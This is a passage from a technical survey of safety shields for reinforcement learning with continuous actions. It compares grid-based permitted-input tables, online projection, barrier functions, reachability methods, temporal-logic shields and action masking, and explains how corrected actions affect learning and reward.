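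The scalar system preserves both orders, but its safe set has a lower limit as well as an upper one. In the cell at 0.1, the safe input 0 would certify every input from −2 to 0 if only the upper limit mattered, but −2 can push the state below the lower limit.

If two inputs are safe from the same cell, any input between them is also safe, because its successor lies between theirs and S\* has no gaps. In the cell at 0.3, inputs −1 and 0 are permitted, so all of [−1, 0] is certified, including the useful value −0.35, without computing another successor set. This certifies no additional inputs in a cell with only one permitted input.

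Monotone structure also makes synthesis much faster. Ivanova reports that a lazy algorithm found the most permissive safety controller for the car-following problem in 18 seconds, about 23 times faster than an older method, with 31 intervals for each of three state variables. The lazy algorithm explores only the parts of the abstraction it needs. Doubling the number of inputs from 20 to 40 increased its running time by only 23%, while the older method's running time roughly doubled, judging from the reported ratios.

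Sonmez and colleagues store only the height of the safe region in each column of cells. A binary search updates each height, and a graphics processor handles the columns in parallel. On a cruise-control problem with a billion cells, their method took 17 milliseconds, compared with 126 seconds for an improved lazy algorithm. Three-dimensional problems with 10¹⁴ cells took between 8 and 70 seconds. The method outputs only the winning region, so a shield would still need the highest permitted input for each cell, which a binary search over the inputs could find.

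In a driving example from Sonmez and colleagues, a car must wait for one oncoming vehicle and then turn left before the next arrives. Lower torque is safer for waiting and higher torque is safer for turning. The safety condition for waiting therefore certifies all torques below one limit, and the condition for turning certifies all torques above another. These ranges may not overlap, so they do not claim that the car can satisfy both conditions forever. In their simulation, a controller sampled continuous torques and received a penalty for predicted states outside either region. They recomputed the regions in 62 to 77 milliseconds on average when the oncoming speeds changed, but the controller has no formal safety guarantee.

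Some lazy algorithms don't suit a shield because they leave out safe inputs. In *Lazy Safety Controller Synthesis with Multi-Scale Adaptive-Sampling Abstractions of Nonlinear Systems*, Ivanova and Girard rank the inputs and try a lower-ranked group in a cell only if the higher-ranked ones fail. The controller keeps only the safe inputs of the highest rank that works, and it covers only states it can reach from a given starting set. They describe this as a trade-off between permissiveness and efficiency. A designer could widen the controller's inputs into ranges, but these might be shorter than if the target were the full winning region.

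Ivanova's slides also describe an algorithm that accepts any input in U, the largest possible range, in most cells. It computes safe inputs only for cells on the boundary of the region, where the controller pushes the system back inside. This relies on the system moving continuously, so that it cannot leave the region without crossing a boundary cell, and on the controller reacting when it does. A shield that acts once per time step cannot use the rule unchanged, because the state can move far in a single step. In the scalar example, an input of 2 takes the state from 0.1 to 2.15.

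### Feedback laws as abstract inputs

An abstract input can also be a rule that computes the plant's input from the exact state. In a second cruise-control problem, the following car must neither come too close nor fall too far behind, so the one-sided argument does not apply. For this problem, Ivanova replaces constant inputs with stabilising feedback laws. A lazy algorithm found the same controllable region as the classical algorithm and was 2.58 times faster, and a simulated run stayed safe.

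The scalar example shows why feedback helps. Let the abstract input v stand for the law

u = v − 1.5(x − c)

where c is the centre of the current cell. The correction cancels the stretching of the cell, so the next state is 1.5c + v + w wherever in the cell the system started. The cell width disappears from the budget condition for single inputs, and the guaranteed step rises from 1.4 to 1.7.

Feedback also works well with widening. In the cell at 0.1, every v from −1.0 to 0.7 is now safe. The correction is zero at x = 0.1, so the shield permits exactly the inputs that are safe from that state, including those the state grid had removed. Elsewhere in the cell, the feedback law shifts the permitted range by the right amount.

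With this approach, the shield needs the exact state as well as the cell, so errors in measuring the state affect the guarantee. The correction can reach 0.15 in either direction, so v has to stay between −1.85 and 1.85 to keep the corrected input within the actuator's limits. At x = 0.9, this removes inputs below −1.85, the same kind of loss that Adimoolam's construction has at the extremes. In a nonlinear system, a feedback law would usually shrink the successor set but not completely remove the effect of the cell width.

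### Continuous actions under random disturbances

A shield that guards against every possible disturbance can be too cautious when disturbances are random and extreme ones are rare. An interval Markov decision process is an abstraction of such a system that stores, for each cell, action and next cell, a lower and an upper bound on the transition probability. *Interval Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Action-Spaces* (Delimpaltadakis, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2022) makes these bounds functions of a continuous action, so the designer does not have to choose a finite list of actions in advance.

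Delimpaltadakis and colleagues' planner looks for the action with the best expected value under the worst probabilities the bounds allow. For a given action, the worst case puts as much probability as possible on the next cells with low values and as little as possible on those with high values. One cell in between takes the remaining probability. They prove that the planner can solve one maximisation problem for each possible in-between cell and keep the best answer.

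These problems are tractable if the bounds have a suitable shape. Linear bounds and an action set with flat sides give linear programs. Concave lower bounds, convex upper bounds and a convex action set give convex programs. If the lower bounds are convex and the upper bounds concave, or if all the bounds are linear, a best action lies at a corner of a flat-sided action set, so considering only a finite list of corners loses no value.

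The failure of {−2, 2} in the scalar example is consistent with this result because the probability bounds there do not have the required shape. From the centre of the safe set, moderate inputs are certain to keep the state inside, but either extreme can push it out. Even where corners are optimal, the result concerns only the best achievable value. A shield that permitted only the corners would still override every action between them.

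Delimpaltadakis and colleagues tested the convex case on one randomly generated model with 25 states and three-dimensional actions. They compared the continuous method with planning over randomly sampled actions.

| Actions considered | Average shortfall in the worst state | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.51% | 88 s |
| 8 | 7.86% | 668 s |
| 27 | 5.17% | 2,170 s |
| 64 | 4.59% | 6,225 s |
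| 125 | 4.32% | 9,736 s |
| Continuous set | 0% | 2,212 s |

The continuous method took about as long as planning with 27 actions. Going from 27 to 125 actions more than quadrupled the time and recovered less than one percentage point. The experiment is small, though, and randomly sampled actions may do worse than well-placed ones. Delimpaltadakis and colleagues only discuss how to build such a model from a physical system, which may require approximating the true bounds with functions of a suitable shape. *A Contracting Dynamical System Perspective toward Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also identifies computing optimal policies as a main challenge when actions are continuous.

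A shield would need the set of all acceptable actions, such as those that keep the system safe with at least a chosen probability. In the convex case, the same decomposition gives this set as a union of convex sets, at most one per cell. The shield could check a proposed action against these sets without sampling other actions.

### No tests with a learning agent

None of these works reports an experiment with a reinforcement-learning agent. In the examples from Girard and from Sonmez and colleagues, predictive and sampling-based controllers chose the continuous inputs, and Delimpaltadakis and colleagues computed a policy directly from a known model. Proofs strongly support using ranges for safety and permissiveness, but without reinforcement-learning experiments there is no direct evidence of how ranges affect learning or reward.

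A learning agent would still face abrupt changes at cell boundaries. For example, the widened table permits an input of 0.1 at x = 0.39, but at x = 0.41 the highest permitted input is −0.05. Within each cell of the scalar example, however, the nearest-input rule no longer makes the executed input jump.

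## Computing safe continuous actions at the current state

A stored range has to be safe from every state in its cell, so it leaves out actions that are safe from only some of those states. On the fourth view, the shield should store no actions at all. It can read the exact state x at run time and compute which continuous actions are safe there:

U_safe(x) = { u in U : f(x, u, w) ∈ S for every w in W }

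Here S is a region in which the system can stay forever, such as the winning region of the safety game. In the scalar example S is [−1, 1], and an input within the actuator's limits is safe exactly when

−0.85 − 1.5x ≤ u ≤ 0.85 − 1.5x

At x = 0.1 this allows the full interval [−1.0, 0.7], which is wider than any range a table can store for the cell.

No sound shield that keeps the system in S can permit more. Computing the safe actions at the current state also removes the jumps at cell boundaries and the unnecessary overrides that remained with the widened table. Between x = 0.39 and x = 0.41, the highest safe input falls only from 0.265 to 0.235.

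### Why one safe step is not enough

A shield that checks only whether the next state is safe can let the system reach a state from which no available input guarantees safety. Suppose the actuator in the scalar example could supply only inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. From x = 0.8, the input −0.5 keeps the next state in [−1, 1] under every disturbance, so the shield allows it. If the disturbance stays at 0.15, the state moves to 0.85 and then to 0.925, even with the input held at −0.5. Another step with the same input and disturbance takes the state to 1.0375, which is outside the safe range. With this actuator, the system can be guaranteed to stay safe forever only if it starts in [−0.7, 0.7].

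An online shield therefore needs an invariant set S from another source, such as the safety game. For every state x in a winning cell c, U_safe(x) contains at least the permitted inputs P(c), so a safe action always exists. Girard's robot experiment similarly used a grid to find the region and an optimiser to choose the inputs.

However, a region computed by solving the game still depends on the list of inputs used to solve it. Like widening, online computation therefore recovers safe actions that input quantization excluded, but it does not restore states that quantization excluded from the region.

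### Optimisers, barrier functions and value functions

The most direct route is action projection, which solves an optimisation problem at each step. If the agent proposes u₀, the shield looks for the u in U that minimises

‖u − u₀‖², subject to R(x, u) ⊆ S

where R(x, u) over-approximates the states reachable from x in one step under input u. For a linear system and a convex region with flat sides, the constraints are linear in u, which makes this a quadratic program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle quickly. In the scalar example, the solution is simply to clip the proposal to the safe interval.

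The problem becomes harder when S isn't convex. A robot may be able to pass an obstacle on either side but not go through it, so the reachable set has to lie wholly beyond at least one of its faces. This requires a yes-or-no variable for each face, which turns the problem into a mixed-integer program. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection Using Reachability Analysis and Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach for nonlinear systems. Its set representation records how the reachable states depend on the action, so the optimiser can use that dependence in its constraints.

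A control barrier function replaces the reachable set with a single inequality. It is a function h that is positive inside S and zero on its boundary. For a continuous-time system ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the shield requires

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

with α > 0. On the boundary h is zero, so the inequality forbids any further decrease, and inside S it limits how fast h can fall. At a fixed state the inequality is linear in u, so finding the closest safe action is again a quadratic program. The designer needs dynamics of this form and a function h for which the actuator can always satisfy the inequality. A controller that acts only at intervals also needs an extra margin or a discrete-time version of the condition.

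The rate limit can remove many safe actions. A discrete-time version requires h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) for every possible next state x′. In the scalar example, with γ = 0.5 and one barrier for each limit (1 − x and 1 + x), the allowed inputs at x = 0.1 run from −0.45 to 0.25. This range is half as wide as the one the widened table stores for the whole cell. Setting γ = 1 restores the full interval, but the shield then intervenes only at the last moment.

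Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the region S as well as the correction. It assigns each state a value V(x), the smallest distance from danger that the controller can guarantee over all future time against the worst disturbance. Let l(x) be the signed distance to the edge of the safe set G, positive inside. A discrete-time version of the calculation starts with V₀ = l and repeats

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of Vₖ(f(x, u, w)) }

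The region S consists of the states whose final value is at least zero. The software stores V on a state grid but maximises over all of U. In continuous time, the quantity to maximise is linear in u whenever the input enters the dynamics linearly, so for a box of inputs, the best choice is a corner and can be found without a search. The method therefore avoids the loss of states caused by a short input list.

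It still needs a state grid. With 100 points per state variable, V needs a million values for three variables and 10¹² for six. Interpolating between grid points also introduces errors, and unlike the over-approximated successor sets of the safety game, these errors can make unsafe actions look safe. A simple filter based on V leaves the agent's actions unchanged while V(x) is well above zero and applies the maximising input when V(x) gets close to zero. This gives the agent a lot of freedom, but the switch to an extreme input can be abrupt.

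### Checking in advance that the search cannot fail

A run-time search for a safe action may find none. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) call a shield proper if it has a safe action for every proposed action, observation and state of its own memory. A proper shield requires a realizable specification, meaning one the controller can meet whatever the environment does. Realizability is stronger than satisfiability, which requires only that some combination of observations and actions meet the specification. The realizability check takes place before deployment and treats observations and the shield's memory as the adversary's moves and the action as the controller's.

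Specifications are written in linear temporal logic modulo theories. Ordinary linear temporal logic combines true-or-false statements with operators such as "always" and "at the next step", and the extension allows those statements to be comparisons between real numbers. For example, suppose an agent is at position x between 0 and 1, and its action a moves it to x + a. The rule "always, a is at least −x" keeps the agent from going below zero. This rule is realizable because a = 0 always satisfies it, and it permits a continuous range of actions.

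Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) explain in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* how software can solve such games even when the variables can take infinitely many values. In their example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the controller answers with an integer y. If x is below 10, y must exceed 9 in the next step. If x is at least 10, y must be at most x in the same step. If x is 5 and then 10, the second y must be above 9 and at most 10, so a shield has to change a proposed 11 to 10.

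The method replaces each comparison, here x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x, with a Boolean variable. Some combinations of truth values are impossible. For example, when x is 15, y cannot be both at most 9 and above 15. The software computes which combinations the controller can produce for each kind of x and adds this information to the specification. A standard tool then solves the resulting finite game, which is realizable exactly when the original is.

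This abstraction is still finite, but it divides the continuous problem using the inequalities in the specification instead of a uniform grid. Each Boolean move represents a set of numerical outputs, much as a certified range does in a grid-based shield. For example, if the shield permits "y > 9 and y ≤ x", it allows every y that satisfies both comparisons.

The shield can still override safe actions. Rodríguez and colleagues describe a version built from a single winning strategy, which is quicker to compute but overrides any output that satisfies a different combination from the one the strategy chose. A version built from the whole winning region avoids this. Another shortcut ignores an environment move if some other move leaves the controller fewer options. This preserves realizability, but the shield then treats easy situations as if they were harder and intervenes more often.

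When the shield finds an output unsafe, an optimising solver can look for the closest safe one. A closest safe value always exists for integers but may not for real numbers. For example, if the output is 8 and the safe values are all real numbers above 9, none of them is the closest to 8. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore accept a safe value whose distance from the output is within a chosen tolerance of the smallest possible distance. The tolerance affects only how close the correction is, because the safety rule remains a hard constraint.

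Kim and colleagues apply these tools to robots, whose rules often refer to earlier states. A general operator for "the previous value of x" can prevent the realizability check from terminating. They avoid this operator by expressing the relevant part of the next state in terms of the current state and action, and they prove that the check always terminates for specifications that allow this. This substitution assumes deterministic dynamics, so it does not cover an unknown disturbance w like the one in the grid-based game. When a specification fails the check, the designer has to change the rules, the model or the range of inputs. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to find out why a specification failed.

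### A robot with continuous speed and steering

In the main experiment of *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated robot has to reach a target in an unknown room. It measures distances along 23 lidar rays and outputs continuous linear and angular velocities. In each step the robot turns and then moves. One rule forbids a right turn if any ray is shorter than a precomputed threshold, and a matching rule covers left turns. Other rules limit forward or backward movement to the free distance measured in that direction after the turn.

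A collision rule alone can leave the robot turning back and forth in front of an obstacle, so Kim and colleagues added a rule that forbids repeating a recent action in the same place. Continuous values almost never repeat exactly, so the rule divides poses and actions into cells and rejects an action if it and the current pose fall into the same cells as an entry in a queue of recent moves. This reintroduces a small amount of input quantization, used here to decide which actions count as repetitions.

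This rule can block every safe action. With three action cells and a queue of 100 moves, the shield found no safe action in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 cells and the same queue, this never happened in 500 episodes, but the realizability check showed that it was still possible. The likely reason is that 100 remembered moves can cover all 30 cells at one pose, but a trained robot would rarely try that many different actions there.

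Kim and colleagues tested five policies with a configuration that passed the check, using 100 runs for each of five random seeds. Two policies were fully trained, two came from the middle of training, and the fifth, called "unsafe", was a trained policy with its lidar data removed. The table gives success rates, with collision rates in brackets.

| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | With loop rule | With closest action |
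|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87% (3%) | 87% (0%) | 90% (0%) | 92% (0%) |
| Expert B | 88% (3%) | 87% (0%) | 90% (0%) | 90% (0%) |
| Moderate A | 77% (1%) | 76% (0%) | 79% (0%) | 80% (0%) |
| Moderate B | 85% (4%) | 85% (0%) | 87% (0%) | 87% (0%) |
| Unsafe | 22% (78%) | 40% (0%) | 47% (1%) | 69% (1%) |

The collision rules removed the four ordinary policies' collisions and left their success almost unchanged. Choosing the closest safe action added at most two percentage points to success for these policies but 22 for the unsafe one, which suggests that the choice of replacement matters mainly when the shield intervenes often. The optimiser measured closeness only by angular velocity and ignored changes in speed. The remaining 1% of collisions came from obstacles that the lidar rays did not fully reveal, so the guarantee depends on the sensors as well as the dynamics.

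In a second experiment, four agents had to cross a shared space without coming too close to one another. The shield raised the success rate from 53–66% to 93–97% and eliminated collisions. The gain is large partly because the unshielded agents had not trained to avoid collisions, and a single collision ended an episode in failure. All these policies trained without the shield, so neither experiment shows how an agent learns with access to the full safe action set.

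### Three ways to keep a policy inside the safe set

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski et al., 2024) extends action masking to continuous policies, so that the agent trains with a distribution confined to the allowed actions. Its methods require a convex set of allowed actions A(x) for each state x. In three of the paper's four environments, A(x) is a set of safe actions.

For two quadrotor environments, they start from a region in which the system can always remain. At each state an optimiser looks for the largest set of actions that keeps every possible successor in the region. It searches among zonotopes, which are symmetric convex sets of the form

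{ c + Gβ : every entry of β lies between −1 and 1 }

where c is the centre and the columns of G, called generators, set the directions of the sides. The designer fixes the directions in advance and the optimiser adjusts the centre and the lengths. The dynamics enter as a linear approximation, with the approximation error added to the disturbance. This keeps the problem convex, but the result is only an inner approximation of the safe action set.

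The ray mask shrinks the whole action range U towards the centre of the allowed set. An action u moves along the line through c and u to

c + (λ_A(u) / λ_U(u)) (u − c)

where λ_A(u) and λ_U(u) are the distances from c to the boundaries of the allowed set and of U in that direction. In the scalar example at x = 0.1, the centre is −0.15. The proposal 2 becomes 0.7, the upper safe limit, and −0.3 becomes about −0.22 although it was already safe. An agent that trains with the mask can adapt to this distortion, but the mask is a poor choice for a finished controller.

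With the generator mask, the policy chooses β and the plant receives c + Gβ. The policy therefore needs one output for each generator, and there may be more generators than plant inputs. At x = 0.1, the action is −0.15 + 0.85β, so β = 0.5 gives 0.275. If β is normally distributed with mean m and covariance Σ, the action has mean c + Gm and covariance GΣGᵀ.

The distributional mask is the most similar to discrete masking. It sets the policy's density to zero outside A(x) and divides the remaining density by the probability that the original policy π assigned to A(x), so safe actions keep their relative probabilities. There is no simple formula for sampling from this distribution in several dimensions, so the software takes a random walk inside A(x) before accepting each sample.

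### What the masks do to the policy gradient

A policy-gradient method uses the gradient of the logarithm of the masked policy. For the ray mask, this gradient equals that of the original policy's logarithm, because the stretching factor between u and the executed action does not depend on the policy's parameters. A standard algorithm can therefore treat the ray mask as part of the environment without introducing an error.

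The generator mask has the same property only if G is square and invertible. Otherwise different choices of β can produce the same action, and the update has to use the distribution of the executed action. With u denoting that action, the gradient with respect to the mean is

Gᵀ(GΣGᵀ)⁻¹(u − c − Gm)

For the distributional mask, the correct gradient is

∇ log π(u) − ∇ log ∫ π(v) dv, with the integral taken over A(x)

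The second term accounts for the probability that the original policy placed outside the allowed set. Stolz and colleagues could not compute this term for zonotopes and left it out, which results in a continuous form of naive masking. They suggest that the omission may explain why this mask converged slightly worse.

### Masking against random replacement

The four environments differ in how much of the action range the allowed set covers. In Seeker, an agent moving in a plane must go round a circular obstacle to reach a goal, and safe actions make up 70% of the range on average. Two other tasks require stabilising a quadrotor. Safe actions make up 28% of the range in the version with six state variables and two thrusts, and 25% in the version with 12 state variables and four inputs. In Walker2D, a simulated walking robot with six inputs must stay within a power limit, which about 8% of actions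 satisfy. This limit is the same in every state and is not a safety constraint.

All agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm, with ten random seeds and settings tuned separately for each method. The baseline could choose any action. When the replacement agent proposed an action outside the allowed set, a random action from the set replaced it. The table gives the trained agents' mean return and its standard deviation.

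| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked PPO | −71.0 ± 19.7 | −0.80 ± 0.15 | −1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.2 ± 0.1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 ± 20.0 | −0.25 ± 0.03 | −0.68 ± 0.09 | 235 ± 130 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 ± 16.4 | −0.26 ± 0.05 | −0.63 ± 0.03 | 1,942 ± 993 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 ± 22.0 | −0.25 ± 0.02 | −0.68 ± 0.07 | 1,444 ± 703 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 ± 20.0 | −0.23 ± 0.02 | −0.66 ± 0.02 | – |

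Restricting the actions helped on every task, but masking clearly beat random replacement only in Seeker and Walker2D. On the two quadrotors, the differences between masking and replacement were within the spread of the runs. Stolz and colleagues conclude from the three safety tasks that masking has an advantage when the allowed set is not too small. Walker2D doesn't fit that pattern, because it has the smallest allowed set and one of the largest gaps between masking and replacement.

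Part of the gap in Seeker arises because the replacement agent acted deterministically in the ten plotted test runs and never reached the goal, although it often did during training, when its policy was random. In Walker2D, the baseline failed because each violation of the power limit ended the episode. Without the limit, ordinary PPO earned 2,178 on average, slightly more than the ray mask, but only 0.05% of its actions respected the limit.

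The results support training a continuous policy inside a known safe set. Stolz and colleagues did not test an agent with a finite action list, so the results do not show that a continuous policy would beat one. The comparison also omits action projection, although Krasowski and colleagues' earlier benchmark includes it.

### Solver time and the shape of the safe set

A table lookup takes almost no time, whereas an online shield must finish its calculation before the next action is due. Corsi and colleagues warn that computing shields entirely at run time causes delays that fast systems may not tolerate. In a comparison of shielding techniques, Kim and colleagues do not classify their method as real-time.

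Measured times vary widely with the specification. Rodríguez and colleagues tested ten trained agents in a small navigation task with continuous positions. Their shield reduced the collision rate from 1–6% to zero but increased running time by 182–251%. On 13 other specifications with numerical data, producing an output took about 0.16 milliseconds on average, which would be fast enough for most robots. These tests show that the logical computation can be quick on small problems, but they don't show how it scales to many coupled inputs.

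In Stolz and colleagues' experiments, computing the safe sets was the main computational load during training. The generator mask increased training time from about three minutes to 42 minutes in Seeker and from about half an hour to an hour and a half on the 3D quadrotor. Random replacement needs the same sets and took slightly longer than the generator mask on every task. In Walker2D, where the set is fixed, training with the generator mask took only 1.6 times as long as the baseline. They did not test the distributional mask there because training would have taken about 60 hours, compared with 21 minutes for the baseline.

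An online shield can also exclude safe actions because of the shape it uses for the safe set. To keep the Seeker problem convex, Stolz and colleagues draw a line tangent to the round obstacle on the agent's side and treat everything beyond it as unsafe. Suppose the agent is at the origin and an obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (1.5, 0). The line then rules out any move of more than 0.5 to the right, including a move to (0.6, 1) that would stay clear of the obstacle all the way. A convex set of safe actions also cannot cover the routes on both sides of an obstacle.

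Approximating the safe set with a simpler shape can fail completely. When Stolz and colleagues restricted the 2D quadrotor's safe set to a separate interval for each thrust, their optimiser often found no solution. The quadrotor's rotation depends on the difference between the thrusts and its vertical motion on their sum, so, as with the two motors that push the same object, the safe pairs do not fit well in a box. A list of joint inputs avoids this problem because it can include safe pairs from anywhere in the set.

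The advantage over a grid also shrinks when the state measurement is uncertain. If the sensor in the scalar example can be wrong by up to 0.05, the safe interval at a measured x = 0.1 shrinks from [−1.0, 0.7] to [−0.925, 0.625]. If it can be wrong by up to 0.1, the interval shrinks to [−0.85, 0.55], the same range that the table stores for the cell centred at x = 0.1.

A grid-based shield can serve as the backup an online method needs when its solver runs out of time. If both use the winning region S\*, the shield can execute any input from P(c).

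## How overridden actions affect learning and reward

A shield that corrects actions during training also changes the experience the agent learns from. The reward depends on the corrected action sent to the plant, not the one the agent proposed. One argument for a shared action list is that it avoids this mismatch. The opposing view is that the agent can treat the shield as part of its environment and learn as usual.

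### What correction costs in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that correcting an agent's actions need not lower the return it eventually reaches. The result concerns safety filters, which correct actions on the original continuous system, and the paper distinguishes these from shields built on finite abstractions. A perfect filter covers the largest region in which the system can stay safe and changes only unsafe actions.

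The proof treats the system and the filter together as one environment, in which every proposed action has a safe effect. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with fixed dynamics, bounded rewards and discounting also converges here. A policy whose return is within ε of the best in this environment is also within ε of the best safe policy's return when it runs through the same filter. The two best returns are equal because the filter executes only safe actions and leaves the best safe policy unchanged.

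A shield that executes only the inputs in P(c) changes safe off-grid actions, so it is not a perfect filter. With the nearest-input rule, though, the argument for perfect filters still holds if P(c) replaces the safe action set. An algorithm that converges will reach the best return available with the permitted inputs. The long-run loss then comes from the limited set of inputs and any missing states, and correcting actions adds no further loss. If the rule also uses the previous input, as a rule against switching does, the agent has to observe that input too.

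Oh and colleagues also report experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with safety constraints. Their agents violated no constraints during training, and their final returns matched or exceeded those of unfiltered agents. But the theorem describes the limit of a convergent algorithm. Practical methods with neural networks follow estimated gradients, which can vanish long before the agent finds a good policy.

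### Why many proposals earn the same reward

Many agents with continuous actions have two networks, an actor that proposes actions and a critic that estimates the return Q(x, u) of taking action u in state x. The actor improves by following the critic's slope towards higher values. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) analyses how this slope changes when a shield projects unsafe actions onto a convex safe set.

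All unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to the boundary project to the same boundary point, so they lead to the same next state and earn the same reward, however far outside the safe set they lie. Markgraf and colleagues call this "action aliasing". An accurate critic assigns the same value to every proposal on that line, so its gradient does not push the actor back towards the safe set.

One experiment illustrates the effect of projection at a single fixed state of a quadrotor balancing task. A deterministic policy took 50 gradient steps using a critic trained on random actions. Without a shield, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With projection, the policy's action stayed outside the safe set, and even the projected action was not the best one. The problem depends on the critic's accuracy, and an imperfect critic can make it milder.

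On a grid, the critic is flat for safe actions as well as unsafe ones, whereas with a continuous safe set it is flat only for unsafe actions. In the cell [0.2, 0.4] of the scalar example, the five-input shield permits −1 and 0. The nearest-input rule turns every proposal below −0.5 into −1 and every proposal above −0.5 into 0, so the return is a step function of the proposal, with zero slope on both sides of the step. In the cell [0, 0.2], the return is flat over the whole actuator range, but this does no harm because the shield permits only one input there.

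Random exploration can carry an agent across the step. Suppose that the policy draws its proposal from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and that executing 0 returns Δ more than executing −1. The expected return then rises with m at the rate

(Δ/s) φ((m + 0.5)/s)

where φ is the standard normal density. With m = −1.3 and s = 0.5, the rate is 0.22Δ. With s = 0.2, it is 0.0007Δ, about 330 times smaller. Training often reduces the randomness of a policy, so an agent that has not found the better input by then may stay with the worse one.

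### Where the executed actions end up

Projection also changes which actions the agent explores. At x = 0.1, the continuous inputs from −1.0 to 0.7 are safe. If a policy proposes actions from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, 16% of its proposals fall below this interval and 24% above it. A shield that projects onto the interval therefore executes exactly −1.0 or 0.7 40% of the time.

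Krasowski and colleagues found that when actions concentrate on the boundary, they often lead to states with few safe actions. A few unsafe proposals in a row can then make the safe set very small. In the scalar example, the input 0.7 can take the state from 0.1 to 1.0, where the actuator's limit reduces the width of the safe interval from 1.7 to 1.35.

Random replacement spreads the displaced 40% evenly over the safe interval, while a fixed fallback puts it all on one action. A grid-based shield moves the whole distribution, including the part that was already safe, onto a few points. With the same policy at x = 0.3, the nearest-input rule executes −1 31% of the time and 0 the other 69%. At x = 0.1, it always executes 0. These points need not be near the edge of the safe set, so a grid does not always push the system towards states with little room to manoeuvre, as projection tends to.

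### Four ways to record a corrected action

After each step, a learning algorithm stores the state, the action, the next state and the reward. When a shield has changed the action, the designer has to decide which action to store. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options, written here with u for the proposed action, û for the executed one and p for a penalty:

| Learning tuple | What the algorithm stores after a correction |
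|---|---|
| Naive | (x, u, x′, r) |
| Adaption penalty | (x, u, x′, r − p) |
| Safe action | (x, û, x′, r) |
| Both | (x, u, x′, r − p) and (x, û, x′, r) |

Whether to store the proposed action or the filter's replacement depends on the algorithm. An on-policy method, such as PPO, assumes that its data came from the current policy. An off-policy method, such as DQN, can also learn from actions chosen another way. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, therefore store the proposed action for on-policy learning. For off-policy learning, they consider either action suitable, because the algorithm can learn from the filter's actions as it would from an expert's.

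For a normal policy with mean m and standard deviation s, an on-policy update of the mean multiplies

(u − m)/s²

by the advantage, which measures how much better the return was than the critic expected. Over the policy's own proposals, this factor averages zero, so a constant error in the advantage cancels out. Over executed actions, it usually does not.

Suppose a Gaussian policy has mean m = 0.5 and standard deviation s = 0.5 in the cell [0, 0.2], where the shield always executes 0. With the safe action tuple, which records the executed action a, the factor (a − m)/s² is always −2. If the critic overestimates the state's value by 1, the advantage is −1 on every step, and the update raises the mean, away from the only permitted input. With the naive tuple, which records the action the policy sampled, the same error has no effect on the mean on average.

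For an off-policy method, the safe action tuple is a correct record of the plant, because û did lead from x to x′. On a grid, using this tuple also means the critic is trained only on listed inputs and has to interpolate between them. If input −1 has a value of 4 and input 0 has a value of 6, a smooth critic may slope upwards between them. That slope would point the actor towards the better input, whereas an accurate critic of proposals would be flat there. However, the interpolated values are for inputs that the shield never executes, so they could also mislead the actor. The learning target should likewise use the action the shield would execute at the next state.

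### Charging only for unsafe proposals

A penalty can restore the missing slope by making proposals worse the further they lie from the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues use a common form for continuous safe sets:

p = 0, if u is safe
p = w‖u − û‖², otherwise

where w is a weight and û is the closest safe action. In their experiments with A2C, an on-policy method with a random policy, the penalty clearly improved returns on a pendulum and a quadrotor and slightly improved them on an energy-management task. It slightly reduced them on a navigation task, where the best route passes close to obstacles.

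A designer who applies this penalty to a grid-based shield could easily penalize every change of action. Almost every proposed action is off the grid, so the agent would be penalized for safe actions too. A fixed penalty per change would be even less useful, because the agent would receive it on nearly every step regardless of what it proposed. If episodes can end early, the agent could learn to end them sooner to avoid further penalties.

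The table shows the penalties at x = 0.41 with w = 1. The shield allows only −1 there, although continuous inputs from −1.465 to 0.235 are safe.

| Proposal | Safe? | Charge for every change | Charge if the nearest listed input is forbidden | Charge for distance outside the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.48 | no | 0.23 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| −1.2 | yes | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | yes | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |
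| 0.6 | no | 2.56 | 2.56 | 0.13 |

Penalizing every change gives the safe proposal −0.3 a larger penalty than the unsafe proposal −1.48. Checking the nearest listed input removes some of these penalties, but it still penalizes −0.3 and not −1.48. The penalty in the last column correctly separates safe from unsafe proposals because it uses the distance to the nearest safe action instead of the executed input.

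The software can compute that distance from the exact state or from the range stored for the cell. Using the stored range, −1.45 to −0.05, also penalizes some actions that are safe from the exact state, such as 0.1 at x = 0.41.

Penalizing only unsafe proposals doesn't change the best achievable return, since a policy that proposes only safe actions never incurs the penalty. But it leaves the return flat across the safe range if the shield still executes only −1 there. To remove that flatness too, either the shield has to pass safe off-grid actions unchanged or the agent has to choose directly from the list.

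### The benchmark of replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two stabilisation tasks. In the first, a motor must balance an inverted pendulum. In the second, a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane must hover at a fixed height despite random disturbances. The quadrotor's state has six variables, and the agent controls its thrust and tilt. For each system, the researchers computed a region in which the system can always remain, and the shield accepted an action if every possible next state lay in that region. This check used the exact state, without a grid.

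Five agents were trained with ten random seeds each. Two used PPO, one with continuous actions and the other with discrete actions. TD3 and SAC, two off-policy methods, used continuous actions, and DQN used discrete ones.
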